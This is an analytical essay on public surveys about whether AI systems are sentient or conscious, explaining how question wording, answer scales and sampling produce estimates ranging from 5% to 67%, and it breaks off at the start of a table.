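# Public attitudes toward digital minds and how they change with the question

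## Digital minds and the surveys that ask about them

A digital mind is a computer system that has, or appears to have, mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. Chatbots are the familiar example, while others, such as a human brain copied into software, do not exist and may never. Over the past several years, researchers have asked the public in surveys whether any of these systems can feel, what people would owe them if they could, whether anyone should build them, and whether it would be acceptable for them to replace humanity or merge with it.

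*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported that about one US adult in five believed some existing AI system to be sentient. In a study from the same year, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that two thirds of their respondents attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. This gap is surprising because anyone who thinks ChatGPT is a little conscious must also think that some existing AI is, so a question about any AI should get more yeses than a question about one chatbot. The studies also differed in, among other things, the key word (sentient or conscious), the answer options and the people surveyed. Many respondents may also have had no settled view to report.

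### What the terms mean

Writers use "digital mind" in a broad and a narrow sense. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, applies it to systems that appear to have mental faculties, which includes today's chatbots. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year's research, uses the term for conscious AI when it describes an expert survey "on digital minds". Nobody knows whether a digital mind in this narrow sense exists.

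Three examples help distinguish the remaining terms: a chatbot that writes that it is sad, a warehouse robot that uses a camera to steer around obstacles, and an exact copy of a human brain running on a computer.

A system has subjective experience, or is conscious, if there is something it is like to be that system. A sentient system can also have experiences that are good or bad for it, such as happiness and suffering. Philosophers call these experiences valenced, and *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) equates sentience with valenced consciousness. If the robot had visual experiences, so that red looked some way to it, but never enjoyed or suffered anything, it would be conscious without being sentient. The chatbot's remark about sadness is weak evidence that it feels anything, because a program trained on human writing could produce the remark with or without feeling.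 The brain copy would process information just as the original did, so whether it felt anything would depend on whether feeling comes from that processing or needs living tissue.

Mind perception is a fact about the observer, so somebody who apologises to a chatbot for being rude may perceive a mind in it whether or not it has one. They may also perceive a mind without perceiving feelings in it. The AIMS survey, described below, measures mind perception by asking how far current AI systems can experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational, each from 0 to 100, and averages the four ratings. A respondent who gave 90 to both kinds of thinking and 0 to both kinds of feeling would score 45. The average in the main 2024 sample was 45.6, which by itself is very weak evidence of whether people think AI feels.

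An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, according to a definition by Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum that *AI and Consciousness* (2026) quotes. Smashing the warehouse robot wrongs its owner, but wrongs the robot itself only if the robot has moral status. Philosophers disagree about what gives an entity moral status. Some hold that consciousness is necessary and sufficient, which would include the robot that merely sees red. Sentientists require valenced experience, which would exclude that robot. Ali Ladak, a member of the AIMS team, concludes that sentience is sufficient but may not be necessary. John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", which *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) also describes, would grant a robot comparable status if it behaved like a being that already has moral status. On that view, the chatbot could qualify through its behaviour, without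 anyone first deciding whether it has an inner life.

A survey respondent may hold any of these positions, or none. Someone who answers yes to "is it sentient?" may answer yes or no to "does it deserve protection?", so researchers have to ask both.

### AIMS

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the longest-running source on these questions. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies how people extend moral concern to nonhumans, runs it among US adults. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) set out the method with the first wave in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. For the second wave, published under the same title, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) kept everything the same except the instruction on which numbers to type for "never" and "already" when guessing the year AI would become sentient. The Sentience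 Institute added a one-time supplement on AI safety and language models in summer 2023. In the 2024 wave, the team asked the same questions of two samples from different suppliers.

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Source of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 US adults | Ipsos |
| AIMS 2023, main | April–May 2023 | 1,169 US adults | Ipsos |
| AIMS 2023, supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Nationally representative sample |
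| AIMS 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 and 1,510 US adults | Ipsos and Prolific |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 825 US adults | Prolific |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 582 AI researchers | Email invitation |

AIMS respondents read that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". The survey defines "robots/AIs" very broadly, as intelligent entities that humans build, with or without a body, now or in the future, including robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains. Respondents then answer yes, no or not sure to whether any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient. The question names no system, so one person may be thinking of ChatGPT, another of a robot vacuum cleaner, and another of a system they imagine a laboratory is hiding.

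The order of the questions matters too. Respondents reach that item only after two blocks of statements about how to treat AIs and how AIs fit into society, and many of those statements contain the words "sentient robots/AIs". Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably implied that artificial sentience was possible. They preferred direct statements to hypothetical ones because people might interpret a hypothetical differently over the years.

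### The survey by Dreksler and colleagues

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave the public and AI researchers the same questionnaire. They emailed a random selection of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2022, and only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. However, the invitation disclosed no topic beyond AI, so people with strong feelings about machine consciousness had no special reason to sign up.

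The survey's central term is subjective experience, defined for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". The definition also gave examples of perceptions (seeing, hearing) and feelings (pleasure, pain), and ended with the idea that there is something it is like to be the system. Respondents could reread the definition later by hovering over the term.

Subjective experience, as Dreksler and colleagues define it, is broader than sentience as AIMS defines it. By these definitions, the warehouse robot that sees the colour red but finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant has subjective experience but is not sentient, so someone could consistently answer yes to the first survey and no to AIMS. However, a hurried respondent could read "perceiving and feeling" in Dreksler and colleagues' wording as two requirements rather than two examples, and would then be answering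 something close to the AIMS question. Dreksler and colleagues warn that emphasising pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical.

Before showing any definition, Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents what they took the terms to mean. Each person saw one of three words, "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency", and ticked which of eight capacities it required. Among members of the public who saw "sentience", 83% ticked self-awareness and 77% perception and awareness. Only 59% ticked the capacity for positive or negative experiences, which is the entire AIMS definition, and 49% ticked subjective experience. The results for "consciousness" were similar, led by self-awareness at 88%. Without a definition, many people seem to associate both words with a system knowing that it exists. Questionnaire definitions are meant to override such associations, but Dreksler and colleagues note that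 their respondents may not have engaged with the definitions in much depth.

### Reading the percentages

Nearly all of these respondents come from online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. To make a panel sample resemble the country, researchers set quotas, such as a fixed share of women or of people over 55, and then weight the answers. If people without a degree are 60% of adults but 50% of the sample, each of them counts as 1.2 people. Weighting reduces precision, so the 1,232 respondents in AIMS 2021 gave results about as precise as 942 unweighted respondents would. The sampling error on a percentage was still only about three points either way, too small to explain a difference between one fifth and two thirds.

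However, a sample is representative only on the traits its recruiters balanced. In its 2024 wave, the AIMS team compared a sample from Ipsos, which balances age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, with a "representative sample" from the recruitment platform Prolific, which balances age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found significant differences on 82% of the items. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample, and 11% thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 17%. Differences in age, politics, experience with AI and similar traits explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern, so reweighting would not have closed it. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited their public sample through Prolific, and only about a tenth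 of it had never used a generative AI system. Its answers may therefore misrepresent the country as a whole, perhaps by making it look too sceptical.

Most of the moral and political questions in both surveys are statements to agree or disagree with. This format is prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever they read. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that acquiescence or a wish to look kind may have affected their results. They are partly reassured that respondents also endorsed unfriendly statements, such as that robots and AIs should be subservient to humans. That is a fair reply to the worry about looking kind, but it does little to rule out acquiescence, since a person who agrees with everything would agree with subservience as well.

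How a survey counts people without an opinion can change its results considerably. AIMS offers six degrees of agreement and disagreement, no neutral middle, and a separate "no opinion" option. On average, between 11% and 18% chose "no opinion" on the groups of items about AI, compared with 4% to 5% on those about animals and the environment. The team leaves these people out when it reports the percentage who agreed, and it counts "somewhat agree" as agreement. In 2021, for example, 48% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. If "no opinion" was as common on that statement as on its group of items overall (17%), only about 40% of everyone asked agreed. For its combined scores, the team instead places "no opinion" at the midpoint, as if it were a neutral answer.

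Dreksler and colleagues use a five-point scale with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle, plus an "I don't know" option, and include all respondents in the percentages. In their survey, 43% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for their own sake, 32% disagreed, 20% chose the middle option and 5% did not know. Excluding the last two groups raises agreement to 57%. An AIMS-style question would not have produced exactly that figure, because some people in the middle would have leaned one way when pressed. Still, the difference between a majority in one survey and a minority in the other may reflect only the answer options.

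Separate surveys always differ in several ways at once, which makes their results hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing two or more versions of a question and randomly assigning respondents to them. The groups then differ only by chance, so any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the versions. Dreksler and colleagues did this with their forecasting questions. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by a given year, and others gave the year by which that probability would reach a given level. After the team converted both kinds of answer into the same form, the median forecasts did not differ detectably.

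They also used random assignment with a vignette, a short scenario whose details vary between groups. Respondents imagined working in 2034 at a company whose largest AI model, they had come to believe, might have subjective experience. One group learned that the company had safeguards against painful experiences in the system, another that it had none, and a third heard nothing about safeguards. Support for the project was about one point lower on the five-point scale without safeguards than with them. Here the versions described different projects, so a person with firm opinions could well support one and oppose the other.

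## What it means to hold a determinate view, and how a survey can test for one

A person has a determinate view on a question if the view is definite enough to fix their answer however the question is worded. The view does not have to be confident or extreme. Someone who puts the chance that ChatGPT feels anything at 30% has a determinate view if they would say about 30% again next month, and would pick the matching point on a scale that used words instead of numbers. Whether shifting answers show that people lack such views depends on what a survey answer reports, which researchers have argued about since the 1960s.

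### What a survey answer reports

A survey question about age retrieves an answer the respondent already has, but on a policy question the respondent may have no opinion to retrieve. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Most people who read polls side with one of the first two, assuming that an opinion exists before anyone asks about it and that the question retrieves it, perhaps with some error. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025), a paper on polling as a kind of conversation, compares this stored-attitude account to a vending machine, which delivers whatever is in the slot that matches the code.

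The classic evidence that people can answer survey questions without holding a view comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers just as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers would have been less accurate predictors.

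Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people hold perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answers as if flipping a coin. The model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion on that question. Other questions fitted less well, and he supposed that a small additional group had sincerely changed sides. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he named the unstable answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

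In the best-known example of non-attitudes, George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law he had made up. About a third gave a firm opinion, according to a University of Cincinnati notice about a *Vanity Fair* article (2019). That proportion can vary with the survey. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) experimented with three invented issues and traced the answers largely to how interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know". The survey researcher Tom Smith (1981) gives an example on a real topic in *Nonattitudes*. When a 1978 survey asked people how liberal or conservative they were, 22.4% said they did not know if the interviewer offered that option, compared with 4.7% if the interviewer did not mention it.

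Critics of Converse blamed unstable answers on the questions instead of the respondents. Christopher Achen, who reanalysed the same interviews in 1975, concluded that most of the instability was measurement error. A person with a steady but moderate position may lean slightly one way on a vague question in one interview and slightly the other way in the next. Converse had a partial answer. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions, even though bad wording should have affected them too. Smith thinks both sides made their distinctions too sharp. It is unclear how empty an answer has to be to count as a non-attitude, and he suggests a continuum between people with firm attitudes and people with none.

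John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that unstable respondents often have too many thoughts about an issue, not too few. They call a reason for favouring one side a consideration, and their model has three axioms:

- Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
- People answer by averaging the considerations on their minds at that moment.
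- Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, with recently used ones more likely to do so.

Someone in a hurry may base an answer on a single consideration. In May 1987, for example, a teacher told interviewers that the government should spend more on services because education was in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. On this account, the teacher had real opinions in both months but no overall position on spending that combined them.

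To check whether people are this conflicted, Zaller and Feldman asked respondents what they had been thinking. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of those who reported their thoughts after answering showed some sign of conflict. Interviewers asked another group to stop and think before answering, and about 75% of that group showed some sign of conflict. The second group also got more prompts and talked more, so some of the increase may come from having more talk in which to find conflict. The thoughts people reported correlated with their answers at about 0.7 when they reported them after answering and about 0.4 when they reported them before. I put more weight on the lower figure because people can invent reasons for an answer they have already given.

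Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four steps, an account they later expanded into a book with Lance Rips (2000). Respondents work out what the question is about, search their memories, combine what they find into a judgement, and fit that judgement to the available options. An answer can change at any step, so two people with the same thoughts may choose different options.

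In Zaller and Feldman's model, the considerations exist before the interview, but in Slovic's account a constructed preference can also depend on the method a researcher uses to ask for it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this by offering players at a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

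These reversals probably occur because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which an opinion survey provides. Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

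These accounts all assume that respondents are trying to report what they think. *How We Do Things with Surveys* points out that they may instead be showing support for their party, presenting themselves as good citizens or trying to annoy a researcher they distrust. A person could therefore hold a determinate view and give unstable answers, or hold no view and reliably repeat what their side is supposed to say.

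### Wording effects and content effects

The textbook example of a wording effect comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things, and they use different names for some of these things with randomly chosen parts of the sample. Smith (2006) found in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* that, across 15 surveys, the share answering "too little" averaged 43.7 percentage points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor". But changing "the military, armaments, and defense" to "national defense" made a difference of less than one point.

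"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not mean the same thing, though. Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), argues that "welfare" also brings waste and bureaucracy to mind. In most of the surveys he checked, people who thought their taxes were too high were less supportive of welfare spending but no less supportive of spending on the poor. Somebody who wants to help poor people but thinks existing programmes waste money could consistently support assistance to the poor and oppose welfare.

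A more recent experiment also suggests that the word "welfare" does not explain the whole gap. In YouGov's *Government Welfare* survey (2024), half the respondents read about government "welfare" and half about government "assistance", but both halves saw the same list of recipients. YouGov reported no significant difference. For example, 38% thought unemployed people got too little "welfare" and 41% thought they got too little "assistance". With about 550 people in each half, a gap of 40 points would have been obvious. Perhaps the older gap arose mainly because only one version mentioned the poor. This is only a guess, because people may also dislike the word less than they did in 2004, and the YouGov questions differed in other ways.

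Researchers can isolate the effect of wording more cleanly by comparing responses to logically equivalent statements, such as "10% of the bridges are unsafe" and "90% of the bridges are safe". In experiments on a range of social problems, Amy Lerman and colleagues found that people consistently evaluated a problem differently depending on whether it was described in positive or equivalent negative terms.

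A content effect is different because the thing described changes. Suppose a town wants to build a swimming pool, and one group of residents reads that it will cost each household $20 while another reads $500. A resident who thinks the pool is worth $100 would support the first proposal and oppose the second, and both answers would follow from the same definite view.

Effects are harder to classify when a question mentions a cost without changing it. One spending question on the General Social Survey reminds respondents that "much more" spending might require a tax increase. A critic at Econlib (2008) complained that this implies moderate increases are free, and predicted that a better reminder would reduce support for spending, but he gave no measurements. If he is right, the drop would be a content effect for people who had assumed someone else would pay, and a wording effect for people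 who already knew about the taxes but had not thought of them.

To check whether two versions of a question differ in content, we can imagine showing a respondent both side by side. If the respondent gave different answers and would stand by both, the versions probably differ in content, but if they would feel obliged to withdraw one, only the wording changed. By this check, replacing "conscious" with "sentient" changes the content for a philosopher. But Dreksler and colleagues found that many respondents associate both words mainly with self-awareness, and for them the replacement may change only the wording.

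### Uncertain facts and conditional views

Suppose a survey asks whether the law should stop a company from deleting its chatbot. One respondent has never thought about it and has no opinion. Another is sure that the law should protect anything that can suffer, but does not know whether the chatbot can suffer. A third would support such a law only if other countries passed it too. All three might answer yes today and no next month, but only the first has no view about what the law should do.

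Survey researchers often confuse ignorance of facts with the absence of an opinion. In a Gallup poll that Smith discusses, 96% gave an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, while 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced. Smith takes such gaps as a hint that some respondents gave opinions they did not really hold. This seems too quick, since a person can want a balanced budget without knowing whether the country has one. An older Illinois survey provides better evidence for his conclusion. Depending on the issue, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in the question gave an opinion anyway.

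Conditional views are hard to measure when a question leaves out the condition. *How We Do Things with Surveys* gives the example of democratic norms. Some people think that their candidate should accept defeat only if the other side would do the same, so to answer a question about accepting defeat, they have to guess what the other side would do. Their answer can then change with their guess even though their view stays the same.

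Researchers can reduce both problems by stating the missing fact in the question. They can ask how the law should treat an AI that definitely suffers, and ask separately how likely it is that a given chatbot suffers. If answers to the first question are stable and answers to the second are not, people are unsure of the facts. If answers to the first question are also unstable, there is stronger evidence that people lack a view, though it is not conclusive because no scenario mentions everything a respondent might care about.

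### Asking the same question again

Five tests follow from the definition of a determinate view. A person who has one should give the same answer when the question is repeated and when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Their answers to related questions should cohere, and weak prompts should not change them. Further reflection should lead the person to the same answer wherever they start.

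Re-asking comes with a simple calculation based on Converse's black and white model. Let *h* be the share of people with fixed views on a yes-or-no question, and let everyone else answer at random with equal chance. People with fixed views always repeat their answer. A person answering at random says yes twice a quarter of the time and no twice a quarter of the time, and so repeats half the time. The share who repeat is therefore

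*r* = *h* + (1 − *h*)/2 = (1 + *h*)/2, which gives *h* = 2*r* − 1.

If 70% repeat their answer, *h* is 40%. Out of 100 people, 40 repeat because they have a view and 30 repeat by luck, so the repetition rate can be fairly high even when most people have no view. Converse's repetition rate of 13 in 20 would imply that 30% had fixed views.

The calculation assumes that nobody with a view changes it between interviews or reports it wrongly. It also assumes that people without a view favour neither answer and are not influenced by remembering their earlier one. If people without views instead say yes 80% of the time, perhaps because they tend to agree with statements, they repeat their answers 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A repetition rate of 70% would then imply that only about 6% of people had fixed views.

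The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose that everyone has a fixed view but gives the wrong answer 18% of the time, through carelessness or because the question is vague. About 70% would still give the same answer in two interviews. If true opinions are evenly divided, a third interview would not distinguish this model from the coin-flipping model, because both predict the same pattern of answers. A fourth interview would, but very few surveys ask anyone the same question four times. The coin-flipping model predicts that 22.5% of people will say yes twice and no twice, while the error model predicts about 13%.

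### Asking the question in other words

Most wording experiments show each respondent only one version of a question, so nobody observes how that person would have answered the other. The results still put limits on how many people's answers depend on the wording. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares who agree under each version. Some people would agree with both versions, some with neither, some only with the first and some only with the second. The last two groups' answers depend on the wording.

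The difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ equals the difference in size between those two groups, because everyone else adds the same amount to both figures. Together, the two groups therefore make up at least |*p*₁ − *p*₂| of respondents. Their combined share can't exceed *p*₁ + *p*₂, which it reaches when nobody agrees with both versions, or 2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂, which it reaches when nobody rejects both. The smaller of these two numbers is the upper limit.

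Smith reports that in the 1985 General Social Survey, 64.7% wanted more spending on "assistance to the poor" and 19.3% wanted more on "welfare". Between 45.4% and 84% of people would therefore have answered differently under the other wording. For the YouGov figures of 38% and 41%, the range is 3% to 79%. A small average difference is thus very weak evidence that individuals have determinate views, since many people may be switching in opposite directions and cancelling each other out.

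These limits assume random assignment, samples large enough to make chance differences negligible, and similar non-response rates for both versions. They also assume that each person has one definite answer to each version. If some people answer partly at random, the lower limit still holds for the share whose chance of agreeing depends on the wording, but the upper limit does not. If the versions differ in content, as "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may, some people counted as switching have determinate views.

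A better design would ask everyone twice, using the same wording again for half of them and the alternative wording for the other half. If 80% of the first group repeat their answer but only 60% of the second group do, the extra 20 points of switching come from the change in wording rather than general instability.

### Coherence, weak prompts and reflection

Coherence is easiest to judge when one answer logically implies another. A person who says that ChatGPT is conscious but that no existing AI is has made a mistake, misread a question or not formed a view. Most related opinions are more loosely connected. Coppock and Green (2022) found that changing one political attitude did not necessarily change related ones, even among political elites, whose opinions normally went together. A person can therefore change one opinion without adjusting a related one and still hold definite opinions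 on both.

A weak prompt gives the respondent no good reason to change their answer. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure rose to 73%. The earlier question gave no new information about Soviet reporters, but it reminded people of fairness. Someone who had already weighed fairness would have had no reason to change their answer.

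Party labels can have a similar effect. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed the same or got worse. Mentioning the opposing party lowered ratings by 5 to 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, equivalent to between a tenth and a fifth of respondents moving down one step. The cue therefore influenced people's answers without dominating them. Some respondents may also have understood the figures but answered negatively to criticise the other party.

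Reflection matters especially for digital minds, since Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who have thought little about the subject may give unstable answers. Researchers can randomly assign people different opening versions of a question, give everyone the same arguments and time to think, and then see whether the groups' answers converge. Deliberative polls give groups of citizens time and arguments in the same way. Researchers would also need to re-ask individuals because, as in a wording experiment, similar percentages can hide changes in individual answers.

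Even if individuals settled on stable answers, they might have formed their views during the exercise. To find out, researchers would need their answers from before it began. If most people were already giving the answers they later settled on, they probably held those views beforehand. If their early answers were close to random, reflection probably helped them form their views.

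## Attributing sentience to today's AI systems

Estimates of how many people think today's AI systems experience anything range from 5% to 67%. Differences in the questions and in how researchers counted the answers explain much more of this spread than improvements in chatbots do, because the lowest and highest estimates both come from 2023.

### The main estimates

The figure of about one in five comes from the spring 2023 AIMS survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18.8% of respondents said some existing robot or AI was sentient, 42.2% said none was, and 39.0% were not sure. The team repeated the question in its 2023 supplement, where it also asked about ChatGPT by name. Answers to the repeated question did not differ significantly between waves.

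The "not sure" group was twice the size of the "yes" group, so it matters which way its members lean. Another question in the same survey asked how many years it would take for robots/AIs to become sentient. Respondents could type a number or choose "already" or "never", but could not say that they were unsure. 20.0% chose "already", 10.0% chose "never" and 70% gave a number. The share who thought that sentient AI existed was therefore only about one point higher without a "not sure" option. Most unsure people probably do not lean towards yes, at least when they can name a future date instead.

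About half of the public sample surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues estimated the probability "that an AI system exists in 2024 (today) that has subjective experience". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. At least a quarter of these people answered 0%, and at least a quarter answered 25% or more.

The highest estimate comes from Colombatto and Fleming, who gave 300 US adults a short description of ChatGPT and asked them to rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% attributed at least the possibility of conscious experience to it. About a year later, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming used the same scale with 410 people, and 57% chose a number above 1 (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025).

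The lowest estimate is 5%, the share of British adults who told the polling company Public First that they thought the most advanced AI could feel pain. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) also reports that 97% thought dogs or cats could, 70% thought goldfish could, and 64% thought ants could. In the American edition of the poll, the figures were 8% for AI and 66% for goldfish (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023).

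| Survey | Respondents | Question and scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS (Anthis and colleagues) | 1,169 US adults, April–May 2023 | Whether any "robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient: yes, no, not sure | 18.8% yes, 42.2% no, 39.0% not sure |
| AIMS (Anthis and colleagues) | The same | Years until robots/AIs are sentient: a number, already, never | 20.0% already |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 368 US adults, May 2024 | Probability that an AI with subjective experience exists: 0% to 100% | Median 5%, mean 16% |
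| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US adults, 2023 | ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience: 1 to 100 | 67% above 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults, July–August 2024 | The same | 57% above 1, median 6, mean 21.5 |
| Public First, UK (Dupont and colleagues) | 2,003 UK adults, March 2023 | Whether the most advanced AI can feel pain | 5% think it can |
| Public First, US (Dupont and colleagues) | 2,052 US adults, March 2023 | The same | 8% think it can |

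All of these respondents were American or British and answered in 2023 or 2024, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now, so the figures may be a poor guide to what people in other countries think, or to what Americans and Britons think today.

The Public First figures are probably low partly because pain is narrower than sentience or consciousness. A respondent could think an AI gets sad without thinking it feels pain, especially if they associate pain with nerves and injuries. The American figure of 8% is less than half the AIMS figure, although AIMS surveyed the same country only a month or two later. When the British poll asked which animal's intelligence came closest to that of the most advanced AI, 27% chose a human adult and only 10% chose a dog, so respondents were not dismissive of AI in general.

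The pain question is still relevant to consciousness. In the same British poll, 52% said an AI would have to be able to feel pain before they considered it conscious, and 62% said it would have to experience emotions. Anyone in the first group who thinks no AI feels pain should also think no AI is conscious.

### How the same people can produce 67% and 5%

Colombatto and Fleming's 67% includes everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 (it "clearly has conscious experiences"). Someone who chose 2 because they hesitated to rule anything out therefore counts the same as someone who chose 100.

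Descriptions of the result have often made it sound stronger than it is. The University of Waterloo's press release for the study, *Is AI conscious?*, says in its headline that most people say yes, and quotes Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review article, cites the study as evidence that chatbots tend to elicit "high attributions of consciousness". The count of people who gave ratings above 1 shows that many attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, but not that they attributed much.

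In the follow-up study, 57% of respondents chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6. The mean was 21.5 because a minority gave very high ratings. Careless clicks near the bottom of the scale can't explain much of the 57%, since at least half of all respondents chose 6 or more, leaving only about 7% between 2 and 5. Most respondents were therefore unwilling to give ChatGPT the lowest rating, but a typical rating was close to it.

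Dreksler and colleagues' results look similar to Colombatto and Fleming's if we count them in the same way. At least a quarter of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents gave a probability of 0% that an AI with subjective experience existed, and at least half gave 5% or more, so between 50% and 75% gave some chance. Colombatto and Fleming's 67% falls inside that range. The two surveys may have found similar attitudes, even though the first has the lowest-sounding median and the second has the highest headline figure.

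Suppose, for example, that 100 people each have a definite probability in mind that ChatGPT is conscious. For simplicity, suppose they also think no other AI could be conscious unless ChatGPT was, so they give the same probability for AI in general. Each person reports this probability on the slider, where the bottom means 0%. If the options are "yes", "no" and "not sure", they answer "yes" at 50% or more, "no" at 5% or less, and "not sure" in between.

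| Chance that ChatGPT is conscious | People | Attributes some consciousness on the slider | Answer when "not sure" is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | No | No |
| 5% | 20 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 17 | Yes | Not sure |
| 25% | 14 | Yes | Not sure |
| 50% | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 6 | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who counts everyone above the bottom of the slider will report that 67% attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT. A second researcher asks for probabilities and lines the answers up from lowest to highest. The 50th and 51st people both say 5%, so the median is 5%, and the mean is

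(33 × 0 + 20 × 5 + 17 × 10 + 14 × 25 + 10 × 50 + 6 × 80) / 100 = 16%.

A third researcher offers "yes", "no" and "not sure", and gets 16% yes, 53% no and 31% not sure. If a fourth researcher offers only "yes" and "no", the people who put the chance of consciousness at 10% or 25% will presumably say no, so the result will be 16% yes and 84% no. The result also depends on how sure people want to be before they say yes. If they say yes only when they think consciousness is more likely than not, the ten people who put the chance at 50% will no longer say yes, and the share saying yes will fall to 6%.

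I chose these numbers to match the published ones, so the match is not evidence that real opinions follow this pattern. But the example shows that the gap between 67% and one in five can arise without anyone being confused or inconsistent, since all 100 people have definite views and report them accurately every time.

Respondents may also have understood the slider differently from one another. The scale has labels only at its ends, so a rating of 10 might mean "there is a 10% chance that ChatGPT is conscious" or "ChatGPT is definitely conscious, but only faintly". Descriptions of the results differ too. Live Science describes the scale as a measure of confidence, the University of Waterloo writes of "some degree of consciousness", and Colombatto and colleagues describe the earlier result as "some possibility" of consciousness.

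The difference could matter a lot. Suppose the 20 people in the second row of the table are in fact certain that ChatGPT has very faint experiences. They still choose 5 on the slider, so the slider results stay the same. But when Dreksler and colleagues ask them how likely it is that an AI with subjective experience exists, they answer 100%. This raises the median from 5% to 17.5% and the mean from 16% to 35%. In the actual survey, three quarters of respondents answered 25% or less, so probably not many were certain of faint experiences.

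The scales also differ in how they treat people who have no view. Someone who has never thought about the question and picks a random point on the slider has a 99% chance of being counted as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT. In AIMS, the same person can choose "not sure". However, someone who has thought carefully and arrived at 40% could also sensibly choose "not sure", so the 39% who did so in 2023 cannot all be counted as having no definite view. Asking about confidence helps a little. Dreksler and colleagues had respondents rate their confidence in their forecasts from 0 to 100, and the public's median rating was 52, which the scale labelled "somewhat confident".

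### Thinking and feeling

People distinguish sharply between thinking and feeling when asked about individual mental faculties. Anthis and colleagues reported averages for each of the four 0–100 ratings in the AIMS measure of mind perception. Respondents to the main 2023 survey rated current robots/AIs, while respondents to that year's supplement rated "current large language models", the type of system behind ChatGPT.

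| Faculty | Robots/AIs | Large language models |
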